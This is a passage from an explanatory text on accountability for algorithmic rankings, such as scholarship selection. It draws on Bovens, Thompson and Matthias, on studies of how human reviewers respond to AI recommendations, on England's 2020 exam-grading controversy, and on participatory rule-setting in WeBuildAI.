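The model letter to A says that the committee's chair can recalculate the score and change the decision. But the chair may not have chosen the 0.6 weight for grades and may be unable to defend it.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain its conduct and may face consequences, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The forum can be a court, an auditor, a parliament, a professional body or a journalist, and it doesn't need the power to punish anyone. For example, an ombudsman usually can't enforce a recommendation but can report to a parliament that will put pressure on the agency.

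Publishing a formula isn't enough for accountability, because the institution doesn't have to reply to anyone who examines the formula. A's letter goes further, since A can send evidence and the chair can change the result, but the chair would be judging the committee's own work. An appeal to someone outside the committee who could order a new ranking would give A a real forum. Applicants to a public university may also be able to go to court or an ombudsman. Applicants to a private charity have fewer options, though data protection law gives them one. After the SCHUFA ruling, the company that supplied the score may have to answer too.

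### Seven choices, several people

Even with a good forum, A has to find the right actor. A ranking usually combines choices by several people, and each of them can refer A to somebody else.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | Whom or what they can blame |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The board or a donor | The donor's wishes, or last year's rules |
| Weights | Experts or committee members | The average, which may match nobody's opinion |
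| Scale | An analyst | The committee that approved the weights |
| Word ratings | Interviewers, using somebody else's table | The table, or the paper it came from |
| Software | A supplier or a member of staff | The settings the committee accepted |
| Cut-off | Whoever sets the budget | The number of applicants |
| Signature | The chair | The ranking |

Suppose A asks why C won. The chair says the committee followed the ranking. The analyst says the weights came from the experts. The experts say they compared grades with income in general and never saw the scale. All three are telling the truth, but A lost because one grade point made up for only 3.75 thousand of monthly income. Nobody chose that figure, which came from combining the experts' weights with the analyst's scale.

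When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. Bovens adds that people join an organisation, follow what they take to be its rules, and often leave before the results appear, so the organisation's conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". An example would be a table of fuzzy numbers that a former employee copied from a journal article.

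Calling the method objective makes the problem worse. The same data may always produce the same list, but people decided what would earn an applicant a high rank, and "The system placed you third" leaves them out.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, treat every member as answerable for everything, or judge each person by their own contribution. He thinks treating every member as answerable for everything is rarely fair, except perhaps in small bodies that decide together. It might be fair to a committee of four that argued over the weights and voted on them, but it wouldn't be fair to an interviewer who only rated one student.

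Thompson prefers personal responsibility, which depends on whether someone helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely. An analyst who chose min-max scaling could say nobody warned them about late applicants like D. That excuse is weak if testing the formula on four invented students would have revealed the problem.

For a scholarship, it makes sense to separate the remedy from the blame. If the office misread A's income, the institution owes A a new decision even if every employee was careful, and A shouldn't have to identify who was responsible first. The institution can then work out internally who chose what, which is much easier if it recorded a name beside each choice before the round began.

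### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that with certain machines there may be nobody it would be fair to blame, which would be a deeper problem than that of many hands. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. Programmers have that control over an ordinary program because they wrote every rule and can inspect and correct it.

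Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings after installation. Matthias concludes that neither the manufacturer nor the operator had enough control to deserve the blame, and calls this a responsibility gap.

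Under Matthias's distinction, people can still be held responsible for a ranking produced by a weighted sum or TOPSIS, because the formula learns nothing and its designers can test it on as many invented applicants as they like. The same is true of the fuzzy expert rules described earlier, since he accepts that people can check and correct rules stored in explicit form.

A committee that chooses pool-dependent scaling can foresee that a newcomer will sometimes change the order of two other students. It might object that it can't foresee the results because it doesn't know who will apply, but that is true only of particular results. The same goes for entropy weights. In the earlier example, somebody chose a rule that could produce a weight of 0.76 for need, even though nobody chose that number.

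A language model is a harder case because nobody can read through the trained model that Hoque and colleagues built and find the rule that makes one profile "Fair" and another "Excellent". Matthias says people can learn how neural networks behave only by testing them.

Still, two parts of Matthias's argument don't apply here. First, Hoque and colleagues train the model before they use it, so a company could test the exact version that will grade its applicants. Second, Matthias assumes that society can't realistically do without learning machines and that no expert is available to check each result. A company with 100 applicants could ask experts to read every profile, as the study did, so its managers can answer for deciding not to. With 50,000 applications, experts couldn't read every one, but they could check a sample, and the managers could answer for the error rate.

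The managers can explain why they chose the model and how they tested it, but nobody can tell a candidate why the model gave a particular grade. A person can grade the text again, but this helps only if that person is willing and able to give a different grade.

### Do human reviewers correct the recommendation?

Many governments assume that human oversight of algorithms works. Ben Green examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that people often can't do the job the policies give them, and that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. Yet human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for public-sector AI,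 according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

Newer experiments give some support to Green's first point. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview in 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

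The experiment deliberately used candidates of almost equal quality. Someone who followed the AI therefore wasn't picking an obviously worse candidate, and the bias would show up only over many decisions. This makes the result less informative about candidates who clearly differ, but it applies rather well to applicants near a cut-off. If a reviewer sees little difference between A and C, the ranking may well determine which one they choose.

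In a 2024 experiment closer to multi-criteria ranking, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, while others saw an AI's grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. One version of the AI ignored gender and nationality. The other used them, strongly favoured men, and came with a warning that relying on it might lead to discrimination. Participants were equally likely to follow either version.

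They may have been responding to incentives rather than being careless. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and the discriminatory version was more accurate in the researchers' tests, at 91% for hiring against 85% for the fairer one. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. A warning about discrimination may therefore not be enough if the reviewer's employer rewards something else.

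*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) gives a more hopeful picture of real recruitment. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where recruiters contact suitable people about vacancies. They divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

| How the portal found candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
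|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched | 0.854 |
| – people they contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – people they found in their own searches | 0.876 |

So recruiters who used the AI's list moved closer to parity than the list itself. It is less clear that looking at the list made them fairer than recruiters who skipped it, because recruiters chose when to look. The AI's own top picks were already slightly closer to parity on the jobs where recruiters looked, at 0.710, so those jobs may have been different. The paper reports this advantage as 0.063 in its significance test, although the two averages differ by 0.041. Kaya works for the portal, and the data don't show who was hired.

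The results may differ from those of the two experiments because the reviewers did different work. Jobindex recruiters were responsible for the final list, viewed an average of about 106 CVs per job, and could look for people the AI had missed. The portal also hid names and photos. Participants in the experiments only chose among the candidates they were shown. If this explanation is right, a scholarship panel should assess some files independently instead of reading down the formula's list for mistakes.

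### What makes a review more than a signature

Reviewers need time. Hindi (2025) quotes an interview in which Green says that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Spending ten minutes on each of the Turkish charity's 335 applicants would take about 56 hours, so a chair who approves the list in an afternoon hasn't reviewed it.

The office can save time by choosing which files to check. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests a method that puts the decisions most affected by bias at the top of the queue. Checking the first 5% found 55% of the candidates harmed by the bias, while checking a random 5% found 6%. The method can find only the kinds of harm that people have thought to measure. A scholarship office could start with the applicants just above and below the cut-off, then add a random sample of the rest in case a large error has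 pushed someone far down the list.

Like an auditor, the reviewer needs the original documents. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that seeing a model's score can anchor a reviewer and shift their effort towards confirming it. A panel can avoid this by rating the interview or essay before it sees the formula's result.

The chair needs authority as much as information. A chair who has to ask the software supplier for permission to change a rank, or who expects trouble for changing one, has a formal right to overrule the ranking but little practical power to do so. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A committee could state in advance that reviewers may correct wrong data and consider a recent job loss, but may not reward a student for making a better general impression.

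Overruling a recommendation can also make hiring decisions worse. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, the fairer AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. German participants tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, and the freedom to depart from a fair recommendation lets such preferences affect the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also describes a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms by Hoffman and colleagues, in which managers who made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations got worse hires on average. That association is a reason to record exceptions, though it doesn't show that every one was a mistake.

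A useful record of an exception should include a reason that somebody else can check, such as "The March payslip shows 5,200, not 6,000" rather than "stronger overall". The institution can then count exceptions by group and by reviewer. Because there are only two awards, if the chair moves A above C, the institution should also tell C why and give C a chance to reply. If the committee set aside some money for correcting mistakes, it could help A without taking the scholarship from C.

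### England's exam grades in 2020

England's school grading in 2020 is an example of a ranking method that failed in public. The government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the overall distribution of grades similar to previous years. Teachers supplied a grade for each student and ranked the students within each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's model made little use of the teachers' grades. It predicted a distribution of grades from the school's past results, adjusted it for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, and assigned grades in the order of the teachers' rankings.

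If the model predicted two top grades in a chemistry class of 20, the student ranked third couldn't get one, however good their work was. For very small classes, it used the teachers' grades, which were generally higher. This helped private schools, where small classes are more common.

When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' grades. Students protested, and four days later the government and Ofqual gave everyone the teacher's grade unless the model's was higher. Many more students then met the conditions of their university offers, so the government had to lift its limits on student numbers. The correction took no places from other students, but somebody had to find the extra places.

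The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", but the model didn't learn or change after its designers finished it. Williamson set the aim, Ofqual designed the method, exam boards applied it and teachers provided the rankings. In July, Parliament's Education Committee had asked Ofqual to publish the model so that outsiders could examine it, but Ofqual published the full details only on results day.

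Officials bore most of the consequences. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned, and the government removed the education department's most senior civil servant, Jonathan Slater. Williamson stayed in office for another year. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the Education Committee that the regulator had preferred to hold exams with social distancing and that Williamson had decided to cancel them. That account may be fair, but it is also a many-hands defence, since Ofqual designed the model that ministers had to abandon.

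The minister and the regulator were accountable by Bovens's definition, because a parliamentary committee could question them both. But that accountability came after the students had their results, and protest helped them more than the appeals system did. The original appeals were narrow and didn't let students challenge their teacher's ranking, even though their grades could depend on it. A rejected scholarship applicant will rarely have thousands of others to protest with, so a working appeals system matters more.

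### Letting affected people set the rule

England's students had little say in the method. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues tried the opposite approach with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends donated food to local organisations. Its donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped design the rule for deciding who gets each donation.

Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty and how recently they had received food. The researchers built a model of each participant's priorities from these answers or from a rule the participant wrote, and participants could check the result. For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings by giving more points to higher places. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count and gave the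 nonprofit's staff the largest share.

Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt the models represented their beliefs and the process was fairer. When applied to past donations, the combined rule sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without much extra travel. It also made the staff notice inconsistencies in their own decisions.

In one respect, this approach suits scholarships less well than food donations, because an organisation that misses one donation may get the next, while a student may apply only once. Current applicants also know their own grades and incomes, so A would have a reason to vote for a high weight on grades. Former applicants, or students too young to apply, would have less to gain.

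The voting rule needs checking too, because additional applicants can change who wins even if they don't win themselves. Suppose three people set weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for grades, using the same fixed scales as before. Their rankings are A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, B, A. If a student gets one point from each voter for every student ranked below them, B gets four points, C three and A two, so B and C win. Then two more students apply, with grade averages of 3.8 and 3.7 and monthly family incomes of 8 and 9 thousand. Both are worse than A on grades and income, and they finish in the last two places. However, the first voter ranks both of them above C, and the new totals are ten points for B, eight for A and seven for C. A now wins instead of C, although every voter still ranks A and C in the same order. Averaging the three weights instead would avoid this, because each student would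 then have one score that doesn't depend on the others.

Helping to set a rule also doesn't make someone answerable for it. Bovens classes consultation and participation as input before a decision, and places accountability after it. The board that adopted the weights owes C an explanation, not a student who helped to set them two years ago. If the board answered that "the students chose them", it would again be shifting responsibility to somebody else.
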